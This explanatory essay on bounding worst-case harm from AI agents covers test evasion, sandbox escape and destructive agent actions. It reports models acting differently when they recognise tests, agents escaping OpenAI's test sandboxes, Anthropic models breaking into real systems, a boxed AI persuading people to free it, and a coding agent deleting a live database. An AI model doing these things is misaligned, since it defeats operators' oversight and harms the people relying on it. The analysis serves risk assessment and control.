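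### When one loss outweighs all the others

These forecasts estimate the chance of a kind of behaviour specified in advance. To estimate the largest loss, an operator might look at the losses so far and add a margin. The margin they need depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose the travel company has recorded the cost of 1,000 mistakes and expects its agent to make a million altogether. If the costs keep following the same distribution, the most expensive of the million is equally likely to be any of them, so there's a one in 1,000 chance that it is among those already recorded. The table shows how much more it might cost than the most expensive mistake recorded so far. In the last two rows, every mistake costs at least $10.

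| Share of mistakes that cost more than x dollars | Cost that one in 1,000 exceeds | Cost that one in a million exceeds | Average cost of the next mistake that breaks the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^(−x/10) | $69 | $138 | The old record plus $10 |
| (10/x)² | $316 | $10,000 | Twice the old record |
| 10/x | $10,000 | $10 million | No finite average |

Doubling the largest loss so far would be a reasonable margin in the first row but far too small in the second. The last two distributions are heavy-tailed, meaning very large losses are rare but not rare enough to ignore. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed if people make little effort to control extreme risks. A single loss could then exceed all of an insurer's other losses, and selling more policies would add to the risk instead of spreading it.

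An operator can try to measure the tail. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the standard method, called peaks over threshold. The operator picks a high threshold and fits a curve called a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it. The curve's shape parameter, ξ, is 0 in the first row of the table, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. A negative ξ means losses have a finite maximum.

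Estimating ξ accurately requires data on many large losses. If the true value is 0.5 and the company has 20 losses above the threshold, the usual estimate has a standard error of about 0.34. The company's data would be roughly compatible with all three rows, so its estimate of the one-in-a-million loss could fall anywhere from about $138 to $10 million.

The curve also leaves out the company's $250,000 bank balance, which limits what one fraudulent payment can take. The company learns that limit from its bank statement, not from past losses. For cases without a defensible loss distribution, *R-BED* (2026) recommends reporting severe but plausible scenarios instead of tail figures such as expected shortfall. This seems right for most new deployments.

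### Evidence that a system can't do it

Tests can also lower the estimate of the maximum harm by showing that a system lacks the skill to carry out a harmful plan. For the travel company, such a result lowers the possible loss from a forged invoice but not from a leak, which takes no skill.

Evidence that a model can't do something can go out of date quickly. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on a practice network that takes 32 steps to attack from start to finish. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If an operator had argued in February that its agent couldn't take over such a network, switching to a newer model could have undermined that argument about two months later.

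Long plans make such sudden changes likely. If each step independently has an 80% chance of success, a model completes all 32 steps in about 0.08% of attempts. That rises to about 3% at 90% per step and about 27% at 96%. Real steps differ in difficulty and aren't independent, but the calculation shows how fairly small improvements can take a model from almost never finishing to finishing often.

Ten attempts also leave a lot of uncertainty. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. If all ten attempts had failed, the 95% upper limit on that rate would still have been 26%.

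### Weak tests and tests that the system recognises

A test may also fail to bring out something a system can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. The system may lack a useful tool, refuse to try, or need more attempts. Angell and colleagues asked five models 313 harmful questions. With one answer per question, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per question, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%.

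The best way to test for the worst case is to give the model every advantage that an attacker or a later operator could give it, including better tools, many attempts and training that removes refusals. Testing still can't cover techniques that nobody has invented yet, so the operator also needs a safety margin. For example, the operator could stop assuming that a model is incapable of an attack once a model completes half the steps of a practice attack on average. Under that rule, the operator would have stopped assuming this with Opus 4.6, before any model had finished the practice attack. The operator would sometimes drop the assumption too early, but that usually does less harm than dropping it too late.

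A system that recognises a test may behave differently during it. When Zhao and colleagues told an agent about the gate, it abandoned its tasks more often than they had predicted from records of uninformed agents. They conclude that test results apply only to situations whose signs of oversight also appeared in testing. Repeating the test doesn't solve this. Kaur explains that if a model first decides whether it is being tested and then follows one strategy throughout, all the results depend on that decision, so further trials add little.

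Testers can respond by building tests from records of real work, and by comparing pairs of runs that differ only in one possible sign of a test. Zhao and colleagues used such pairs to detect the effect of their announcement. Training the model intensively on the task also makes it harder for the model to hide an ability. These methods are fairly convincing for skills, but weaker for an action that a system would take only once, when it was confident that nobody was testing it. The system's harm rate during the test would be zero, and the limit given by the rule of three would apply only to situations where the system thought it might be tested.

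The operator can avoid this problem when testing a safeguard that sits outside the agent. To check that its payment system rejects refunds above $50, the shop can submit a $51 refund itself.

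## Why the worst case is hard to bound for open-ended systems

The shop can check its $50 refund cap with one test because its agent can affect only refunds. An agent that writes free text or code is open-ended, meaning nobody can list its possible outputs and their effects in advance. There are four main arguments that the worst case of such a system is hard to bound. Each has a good reply, but most of the replies involve making the system less open-ended.

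### Effects that pass through people and programs

The first argument is about what happens to an output after the system produces it:

1. A paragraph or a code change does nothing until a person or a program acts on it.
2. What happens then depends on who acts on it and what they have the power to do.
3. The operator often doesn't know who that will be.

If these premises are true, the operator can't find the worst case by examining the output alone. "Take two tablets every four hours" may be good advice for one patient and fatal for another. A code change that cuts a program's timeout from thirty seconds to three would hardly matter on a photo-sharing site, but it could make a hospital's alarm system drop alarms.

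Isolating the system doesn't remove the problem, because its answers can still affect the world. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) mentions informal experiments in which a person playing the AI often persuaded another person to let it out. Games between people are weak evidence about AI systems, but the people who gave in presumably knew what the other player wanted.

In *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, Franco and Gershenson (2026) compare a chatbot that leads someone to commit a crime with a program that passes instructions to another program as data. They conclude that nobody can verify in general whether a text will be unsafe once a human reads it. The comparison is loose, because people can refuse or misunderstand an instruction that a computer would carry out, but a worst-case bound must still cover any text that someone would follow.

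An operator can control what happens after the output by narrowing the system's domain, restricting who receives its outputs, and checking each output before anyone uses it. The offline research agent in Buhl and colleagues' safety case has all three protections.

Each of these measures has gaps. The travel company can ask what each of its agent's 80 recipients has the authority to do, but a hotel clerk who forwards a message to a head office of 300 people adds 300 readers. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) explains that using a language model to judge an agent's actions makes violations less likely but can't rule them out. A fixed rule can give a guarantee, but only for the requirement it enforces. The travel company could write a rule that blocks every attachment, but not one that blocks every misleading paragraph.

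### What undecidability rules out

Another argument comes from computability theory, the study of which questions an algorithm can answer. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, apply it to the question of whether a program will harm people:

1. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will eventually stop.
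2. Given any program T and input I, someone can write a new program that first runs T on I in isolation and then, if T stops, does something that harms people.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.

An algorithm that could always tell whether a program will harm people could also solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. To apply this to a superintelligent system, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can run any program and that at least one of its operations harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can always stop such a system when it would do harm and always let it act when it wouldn't.

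Franco and Gershenson extend the argument to language models with tools. They show that every method of predicting whether agents are safe makes mistakes, because for any such method they can construct an agent that applies the method to itself and then does the opposite of what the method predicts.

If a list of approved tools includes an interpreter (a program that runs whatever code it receives), an agent can run a forbidden program by passing it to the interpreter as data. An operator who approves only Python and a calculator has in effect approved every program that Python can run on that machine.

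The theorem by Alfonseca and colleagues covers all programs at once, but an operator needs an answer about one system. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. People can still build particular systems that are simple enough to check, as they can with access rights, where the general question is also undecidable.

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a Turing machine, a very simple model computer, that has only five working states but runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. When they wrote, no one knew whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop, and they took this as a sign of how hopeless it would be to inspect a superintelligence. An online collaboration has since settled the question for every five-state machine. The general problem of determining whether a program stops is undecidable, but people solved this finite part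 of it, though it took decades.

An operator can also use a check that rejects every program it can't prove safe. If its proofs are correct, the check never approves a dangerous program, but it will reject some harmless ones. Franco and Gershenson prove that no check can block every program with a given dangerous behaviour without also blocking some programs that lack it.

It is often better to limit what the program can affect than to try to predict what it will do. The shop's agent could run any code on a computer connected only to the payment system, and the shop still couldn't lose more than its daily refund budget.

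Real computers also have limited time and memory, which makes the question decidable in principle. An operator could simulate the agent until it stops or returns to an earlier state, after which it would only repeat itself. But an agent with just 1,000 bits of memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states. Franco and Gershenson show that this bounded problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast method that works in all cases, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. They also show that agents that are safe alone can behave unsafely together, so an operator who adds a second verified agent has to check the pair.

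Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a claim about how useful a restricted system would be, and the halting problem does not support it.

### Weaknesses that nobody has listed

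Even an operator who knows every recipient and every tool can't be sure of the worst case, because it depends on weaknesses in the things the system can reach. Nobody has a complete list of these weaknesses, and new ones can appear or be discovered even if the AI system doesn't change.

Suppose 25 of the travel company's hotels use the same booking program, which opens email attachments automatically. On Monday, the company thinks the worst email its agent could send to a hotel would leak 40,000 passport numbers. On Tuesday, a security researcher announces that a specially made attachment can give its sender control of the program. The agent, its permissions and the mail server have not changed, but the company now knows that one email could take over a hotel's booking system, and that a batch of 25 could expose the card details of 250,000 guests if each hotel has 10,000 on file.

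The harm the agent was capable of finding rose on Tuesday because the agent could now read about the flaw, but the maximum within its effective reach stayed the same. If the flaw was five years old, the true maximum had been that high for five years and the company's estimate had been wrong. The maximum within reach rises when a hotel installs the flawed program, which may happen without anyone telling the travel company.

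The best reply is to base the bound on a limit that holds without a list of flaws. If the company keeps only $5,000 in the account that pays suppliers, no flaw in the payment software can take more than $5,000 from it, unless the account can be overdrawn or refilled automatically. If the company deletes passport numbers after each trip and only 1,500 customers have trips coming up, no attachment can leak 40,000 of them.

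This works best for the operator's own money and data. The travel company can't decide how many card details its hotels store. It could have its mail server convert every attachment to plain text, which would block this attack and many unknown ones. But the server may have a flaw too. A day after OpenAI restarted its tests, its agents escaped again through a different flaw. So when a bound depends on other people's software, the operator should give the bound an expiry date and recalculate it whenever that software changes or someone announces a relevant flaw.

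### Outcomes that nobody can learn by trial

An operator might hope to learn about these dangers from experience. The argument against this has three premises:

1. To learn by trial what an action does, somebody has to take it.
2. If the outcome is irreversible, the first trial may already be the catastrophe.
3. An open-ended system keeps meeting situations in which nobody has tried its possible actions.

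In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a version of this for agents that learn from rewards and are strongly asymptotically optimal. In any environment whose behaviour a computer could calculate, such an agent eventually does as well as anything could from the position it has reached.

The theorem states that, for any event, the probability is 1 that either the event happens or the agent eventually loses all real opportunity to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

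The proof first shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. If it gives up on some course of action after a thousand failures, its experience is still compatible with a world in which the next attempt would bring the maximum reward forever. The guarantee covers that world too, so the agent can't give up. If something it can keep trying has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and shrinks towards zero as the attempts continue.

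The theorem assumes that the real world offers no way to get almost the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. This assumption seems safe. But few operators would deploy an agent that has to try everything, and today's language models start with a great deal of knowledge from text. An agent that weighs risks against benefits can also decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile, just as a child who wonders whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough can decide not to try.

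An agent like this is no longer guaranteed to eventually find the best actions, and its safety depends on its prior beliefs, which may be wrong. The theorem rules out unrestricted trial and error as a safe way to find the worst case, but it doesn't show that useful agents are bound to cause disasters.

Testing in a simulated copy of the environment helps to the extent that the copy matches the real world. The agent can also get help from someone who knows more than it does. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. This result applies to an idealised agent that considers every computable environment, and the operator must trust the mentor not to cause a catastrophe.

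Plaut and colleagues (2024) study a mentor-guided agent that doesn't need such calculations. In each round, the agent's action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and multiplying these chances gives its overall chance. They measure how far the agent's overall chance falls short of the mentor's.

Their negative result shows how small risks can add up. Suppose an agent makes a million decisions between two actions, in situations that fall into 10,000 groups, and advice about one group is no help with the others. If the agent asks the mentor 1,000 times, it gets no advice about at least 9,000 groups, and in those it picks the wrong action about half the time. In a version of their construction, each wrong choice has on average a one in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. The mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe, but the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices, so its chance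 of avoiding one is about one in 77,000.

Their positive result is that both the shortfall and the share of decisions that need help can approach zero. It relies on three main assumptions:

- The mentor is almost always safe. The proof only compares the agent with the mentor, so a careless mentor makes the guarantee worthless.
- An action that the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If two situations are a distance d apart, using the mentor's action from one in the other raises the chance of catastrophe by at most L × d, for some constant L.
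- The mentor's behaviour belongs to a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn.

The assumption that similar situations lead to similar harm is doubtful for an email agent. Two email addresses can differ by one letter even though one belongs to a hotel and the other to a thief. A better way of describing situations might treat these two as very different, but somebody would have to find it or train a system to find it.

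The guarantee also weakens as situations become more complicated. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on the shortfall after T decisions shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the limit on the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives the following figures for a million decisions:

| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Limit on the added chance of catastrophe | Limit on questions to the mentor |
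|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |

These are upper limits, so a real agent might do much better. But an email takes far more than ten numbers to describe, and for something that complicated, the proof guarantees very little within any realistic number of decisions. Plaut and colleagues later extended the approach to environments in which the agent's actions affect which situations it meets next. In all these cases, asking for help makes a catastrophic action less likely but doesn't reduce the damage it would do, so ρ stays the same.

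### A bound on the chance of harm from each action

Developers could have a system check each action an agent proposes by estimating its chance of harm, instead of relying on the agent to learn when to ask for help. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask whether such an estimate can be a true upper bound when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct.

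They compare the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the right theory, though nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the right member sees. If the committee instead uses the highest chance of harm that any member predicts, the true chance can't be higher. But one paranoid member could then veto everything, so the method ignores theories that the data have made too implausible.

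Suppose the travel company's agent wants to send a guest list to a hotel's new email address, and the checking system considers four theories:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The hotel has changed its address | 70% | 0.1% |
| The hotel uses an outside booking office | 20% | 1% |
| A former employee still reads the address | 8% | 5% |
| A thief controls the address | 2% | 60% |

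The average chance of harm, weighted by each theory's probability, is about 1.9%. To get a bound, the operator chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and ranks the theories from most to least probable. The method keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory the method keeps. An α of 0.05 drops the theory about the thief and gives a bound of 5%, while an α of 0.01 keeps that theory and gives a bound of 60%.

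Bengio and colleagues prove that if

α < δ × (the probability that the true theory had before any data),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the bound, however many actions the system checks. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. If the true theory began with a probability of one in 100, α has to be below 0.0005. An alarming theory with a probability of only 0.1% would then be enough to block an action.

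The proof assumes that the true theory is on the list from the start with a probability above zero, and that the system can calculate exactly how probable each theory is. It also treats harm as a yes-or-no event, so the result bounds the probability of harm but not its size. The company could address this by defining harm as a loss of more than $20,000 or a leak of more than ten records, so that the bound applies to its own limits.

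The bound also covers only one action at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that if each of an agent's actions has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of harm within 25 actions is about 93%. Even if the company approves only emails with a bound of 0.1%, an agent that sends 1,000 emails a day could send one harmful email a day on average.

A test of the method used a simple game in which an agent chooses repeatedly among ten options whose average rewards it has to learn. Any reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so high rewards are dangerous, as they might be for a company whose profits conflict with safety. With α close to 0, the checking system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as averaging over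 the theories, sometimes a little better or worse.

In this game, the main drawback of the method's guarantee was lost reward. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since a simple theory can fit all the data and still treat harmless actions as dangerous. The system in the game had to consider only 1,024 possible reward patterns, but a theory that explains everything an office agent might encounter would be enormous, and the system would have to search through many such theories before every action. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate the answer, but the network's errors would weaken the guarantee, and the agent might learn to exploit them.

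Later work has focused on building the checking system. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using a "Scientist AI", designed to explain the world without pursuing goals in it, to block actions whose chance of harm exceeds a threshold. It also suggests rejecting questions about extremely unlikely scenarios, because the system's estimates can be unreliable for them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* considers whether training could produce a checking system that hides danger. It proves, under certain assumptions, that the chance of this is at most

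C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous systems among all possible systems that fit the training data equally well, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R should be small because serious harm would take a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, and that C should be small because nothing in the training rewards a system for what its predictions bring about.

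This leaves out much of what an operator needs to know. The theorem covers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, but the travel company could lose 40,000 passport numbers if the checking system wrongly approves one email. The theorem also excludes honest mistakes due to missing data, and it measures safety by what the data support, which may differ from what is true. If nothing in the data points to the flaw in the hotels' booking program, an honest system might approve the attachment that exploits it. A more cautious system could allow for unknown flaws in every program, but it might then reject nearly every attachment.

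### What a bound costs in usefulness

Some restrictions make a system safer with almost no loss of usefulness. PocketOS's coding agent didn't need the token that let it delete the live database, so the company could have removed the token. The travel company can delete an old spreadsheet of passport numbers that nobody uses. An operator should make changes like these first, even if they don't produce a complete bound.

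Further restrictions start to remove things the agent does well. If the travel company's agent saves it $60,000 a year when it writes freely but only $25,000 when it has to choose from 30 approved templates, the tighter bound costs the company $35,000 a year. The low-bandwidth oracle is an extreme case. It can only choose from a list of checked answers, which allows a very firm bound, but it can never give an answer that nobody thought of. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people could isolate a superintelligence completely, but they would lose all its benefits.

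It is hard to bound the harm an open-ended system could cause without making it less useful, because much of its value comes from outputs that nobody planned for. A coding agent that can make an unexpected change to fix an unexpected fault can also make one that opens a security hole. Allowing only known kinds of changes would prevent many such holes, but it would also prevent the repairs that the company most needed the agent to make.

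A company can keep some of this value by letting the agent propose anything and requiring a person to approve each change before it takes effect. This takes staff time and delays changes. If an engineer needs ten minutes to review a change and the agent proposes 200 a day, the reviews take about 33 hours a day, which requires more than four full-time engineers. Review also bounds the harm only if the engineers reliably recognise the worst change, which may be one that nobody has seen before.

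## Estimates made so far, and two worked examples

An operator who can't find an upper bound can still compare their deployment with published estimates. Some estimate the monetary cost of one kind of disaster. In others, AI developers assess their own models and rate several kinds of disaster with a word such as "low". Neither kind estimates the maximum harm within a system's effective reach, but both show how people estimate harm in practice and where they have to guess.

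### The cost of a computer worm

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI estimate how much damage worms that encrypt or destroy data could do if AI made them easier to build. They start from two 2017 worms, estimating that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

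Even these figures for past events are uncertain. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explained its method. It added $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion of lost revenue at the businesses they supplied, for a total of about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars. The study left out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. It may also have counted sales that went to rivals. A rougher calculation, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about his country's losses, gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous global estimate. They scaled up from the costs to English hospitals to get about $1 billion, and consider anything from $1 billion to $4 billion credible.

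Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained a switch that could stop it, and a researcher activated the switch about seven hours after the attack began. NotPetya's makers aimed it at Ukraine. To estimate what versions without these limits would have cost in 2017, Halstead and Righetti try three simple extrapolations:

- WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours, and the number was doubling roughly every 1.2 hours. If it had kept doubling and the damage had grown in proportion, two more hours would have brought the total to $6 billion and eight more hours to $210 billion. After 13 more hours, it would have infected all of the roughly 400 million vulnerable computers and done $3.9 trillion of damage.
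- The minister claimed that NotPetya cost Ukraine 0.5% of its annual output. The same share of the world's output would be $408 billion.
- A Ukrainian official claimed that NotPetya destroyed 5% of the country's computers. The same share worldwide is 100 million machines, which would cost $50 billion to replace at $500 each. (The published table gives $25 billion, apparently through an arithmetic error.) This leaves out all lost business.

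Halstead and Righetti think hundreds of billions of dollars is too high. Defenders would disconnect and repair machines while the worm spread, and any worm slows down as it runs out of new machines to infect. Damage also grows more slowly than infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to stop work, so losing the rest adds less damage.

Halstead and Righetti then look at three worm scenarios that the insurer Lloyd's published in 2019, with losses of $85 billion, $159 billion and $193 billion. These scenarios involve about 30 to 73 million infected computers, far fewer than the hundreds of millions in the WannaCry extrapolation, and losses of less than $3,000 per computer, compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya. Weighing all of this, they conclude that the worst-case versions could have done damage on the order of $100 billion.

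The $100 billion is a judgement based on several weak estimates that disagree. Correcting the $25 billion figure to $50 billion doesn't change it much. Of the five readings of "maximum", the $100 billion is closest to the worst scenario that informed people find credible. For a worm released today, Halstead and Righetti use a range of $10 billion to $150 billion, because computer security has improved since 2017. They add that without access to classified information, it is hard to know how well current defences would work. The figures cover only economic losses, so they exclude deaths at a hospital that lost its computers.

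The average annual damage is far lower than the worst case. Only two worms are known to have done at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025, so the historical average is on the order of $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering each round. They asked about a future in which AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers do the hardest part of building a worm. Using the answers in their model, they estimate that this would raise the expected damage from the first major attack by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. A government might base its spending on these averages, but whether a deployment is low-stakes depends on the worst case of $100 billion.

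The study is about people who misuse AI, but the damage from a worm doesn't depend on who releases it. If an agent can put a self-spreading program on a machine outside its operator's control, that one action could cause damage on this scale. The worm then spreads without the agent, so switching the agent off or limiting how many actions it takes won't stop the worm. In a deployment like this, ρ is as large as the damage from the whole outbreak and Z is one.

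An operator may be right that their agent isn't skilled enough, but that argument depends on the agent's current capability and could soon be out of date. The median expert in the survey expected AI to reach the level of skill described above in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative because of how much models improved in 2026. According to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, researchers have already made a prototype worm that uses AI to learn as it spreads, though only in an isolated virtual environment.

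### Developers' reports on their own models

In 2026, Anthropic published several assessments of how its models could contribute to a catastrophe. They cover more kinds of harm than the worm study, but their conclusions are levels or thresholds, so an operator can't compare them with a limit in dollars or records.

Anthropic's February sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 assesses whether the model's own actions could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It concludes that the risk is "very low but not negligible". It excludes threats in which a person's harmful intent plays a central role, such as a criminal using the model to build a worm.

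METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version and published the result in March. It agreed with the level but considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its confidence came partly from the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against common failures, but little evidence against a catastrophe that might happen once in ten years.

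Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers sabotage along with other threats. One section rates the catastrophic risk from a model that automates research and development as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR had also seen material that Anthropic had not made public. The rating may still be correct, but relying on it would require a better argument than the one METR reviewed.

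Developers also publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and safety tests. In its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached the CB-1 threshold, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns new ones. Anthropic calls the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for previous models, and thinks that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These thresholds show roughly what a model can help with, but not how many people an attacker could harm.

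In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Misalignment here means that a model is, in effect, working towards something that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument behind the new rating. For each kind of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three terms:

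risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

This is much like Nagaraj and Lee's formula for expected harm, except that Anthropic describes the results in words such as "low" and "very unlikely". thezvi accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

Even with good numbers, the formula would give an average. A one in 10 million chance of a $100 billion loss has an expected cost of $10,000, so the rating can be low even when the worst case is enormous. thezvi points out that the analysis also excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. If the PocketOS agent deleted the company's data because it guessed wrongly, the rating would not count that loss. Anthropic has good reason to focus on catastrophes, but most operators are more likely to suffer an ordinary mistake.

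Anthropic argues, in part, that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably have to make many attempts, and that monitoring would catch at least one. This resembles the bad-action threshold in Buhl and colleagues' safety case. thezvi is sceptical, because Anthropic did not notice its models breaking into real systems during tests until it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. The same August report reveals another long gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months. If a rating depends on safeguards, the developer has to know whether they are on.

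The estimates have had different amounts of outside review. The public version of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on Claude Mythos Preview, has redactions, but Anthropic planned to let some external reviewers read the full text. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when thezvi wrote. The table compares these estimates.

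| Estimate | Method | Result | What it leaves out | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti, WannaCry | Scaling up from costs to English hospitals | About $1 billion | Non-economic harm | Peer review |
| Halstead and Righetti, NotPetya | Losses of eight companies and their customers | About $10 billion | Non-economic harm | Peer review |
| Halstead and Righetti, worst-case versions | Three extrapolations, adjusted using judgement and Lloyd's scenarios | On the order of $100 billion | Non-economic harm, and better security since 2017 | Peer review |
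| Anthropic, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Argument from tests and experience | "Very low but not negligible" | Threats where human intent is central | METR agreed but found some claims weak |
| Anthropic, automated research, February | Argument about current models | Very low | Harm by other routes | METR found the support inadequate |
| Anthropic, weapons help from Mythos 5 | Comparison with capability thresholds | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not | The size of a possible attack | METR did some external testing of the model |
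| Anthropic, misalignment, August | Probability, harm and safeguards, in words | "Low" | Sloppy code and honest mistakes | The trust had not requested one |

A shop couldn't use any of these estimates to work out how much its refund agent could lose. For that, an operator has to use figures from their own deployment. The shop and software company below are made up, and so are all their figures.

### A refund agent

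Suppose an online shop has an agent that can issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. It can issue 30 a minute. The shop expects to need four hours to notice a fault and ten minutes to stop the agent, so the correction window is 250 minutes. If every refund in that time is wrong and as large as possible, the window formula gives

30 refunds a minute × 250 minutes × $200 = $1,500,000.

Whether this is an upper bound depends on where the four figures come from.

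| Quantity | Invented figure | Where the shop gets it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest refund | $200 | The payment system rejects anything larger | Bound |
| Rate | 30 a minute | The busiest minute in the shop's records | Guess |
| Time to detection | 4 hours | The slowest response so far | Guess |
| Time to stop the agent | 10 minutes | One practice drill | Guess |

The shop could turn the rate into a bound by setting the payment system to reject any refund after the 30th in a minute. Time to detection is harder to limit. If a fault begins at 4 p.m. on Saturday and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, the window is 40 hours and ten minutes, and the same calculation gives about $14.5 million. The original $1.5 million is therefore the loss in one scenario, where staff are at work and notice the fault about as quickly as before.

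Now suppose the payment system also enforces a daily budget of $20,000 for all copies of the agent together. At full speed, the agent uses this up in 100 refunds, or three minutes and 20 seconds, and can't pay out anything more that day. The $1.5 million becomes $20,000 a day. The weekend fault touches three calendar days, so it could cost $60,000, which is less than half a per cent of its cost without a budget.

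If the shop regards a loss of $100,000 as unacceptable, the bad-action threshold without the budget is 500 refunds, which the agent can issue in under 17 minutes. With the budget, the agent would have to use its full allowance on five different days to cause that loss. Checking the account every day, including weekends, would be enough to prevent it.

The budget can also help the shop detect problems sooner. If the shop normally refunds $8,000 a day, an empty budget at 9:04 a.m. is a clear sign that something is wrong, and the payment system can alert staff immediately. Someone at the shop needs the authority to raise the limit on a busy day, and the agent must not be able to persuade them to do it for a bad reason.

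The budget doesn't limit store credit, cancelled debts or free replacements unless the payment system counts those too.

### If the refund agent can also write to customers

Most refund agents would need to write to customers, if only to tell them that the money is on its way. These messages are outside the $20,000. If the agent can send 30 a minute, it can still send 7,500 during the original window of 250 minutes, and the harm they do has nothing to do with the refund budget:

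- The agent could promise each of those customers $500 in compensation, which comes to $3.75 million. The shop can refuse to let the agent pay, but it may have a legal duty to keep some of the promises, or may choose to keep them to avoid losing customers. How much it would end up paying is a guess.
- It could send one customer's address and orders to another. The shop knows how many customers it has, so it can bound the number of people affected, but not what a stranger would do with the information.
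- It could ask customers to "confirm" their card details on a page that a thief controls. The loss would depend on how many people believed the message and how much money they had.
- It could assure a customer that a heater the shop has recalled is safe to use. The shop can't put a sensible upper limit on the harm from a fire.

The shop could rule out all of these harms with approved templates like the ones suggested for the travel company's email agent, as long as the payment system fills in the amounts and the agent can't change customers' addresses. A person would then have to answer questions about the heater.

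### A coding agent with access to a live service

The next example is a company that sells appointment software to 500 dental clinics. Its coding agent can run commands on the live servers, change and delete data, release new versions to all the clinics and connect to the internet. The database holds 800,000 patient records, and the agent can also delete the backups. The company goes through the same steps as the shop, but guesses appear much earlier:

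1. **Effective reach.** The company can count its clinics and records. It is guessing about everything else, because nobody has tested what each of the agent's credentials opens.
2. **Damage per action.** One command can delete all 800,000 records. The company guesses that clinics would need $5 of staff time to replace each one. If the records leak instead, the cost might be anywhere from $10 to $100 each. For harm to other people's computers, the company can't even count what is at risk.
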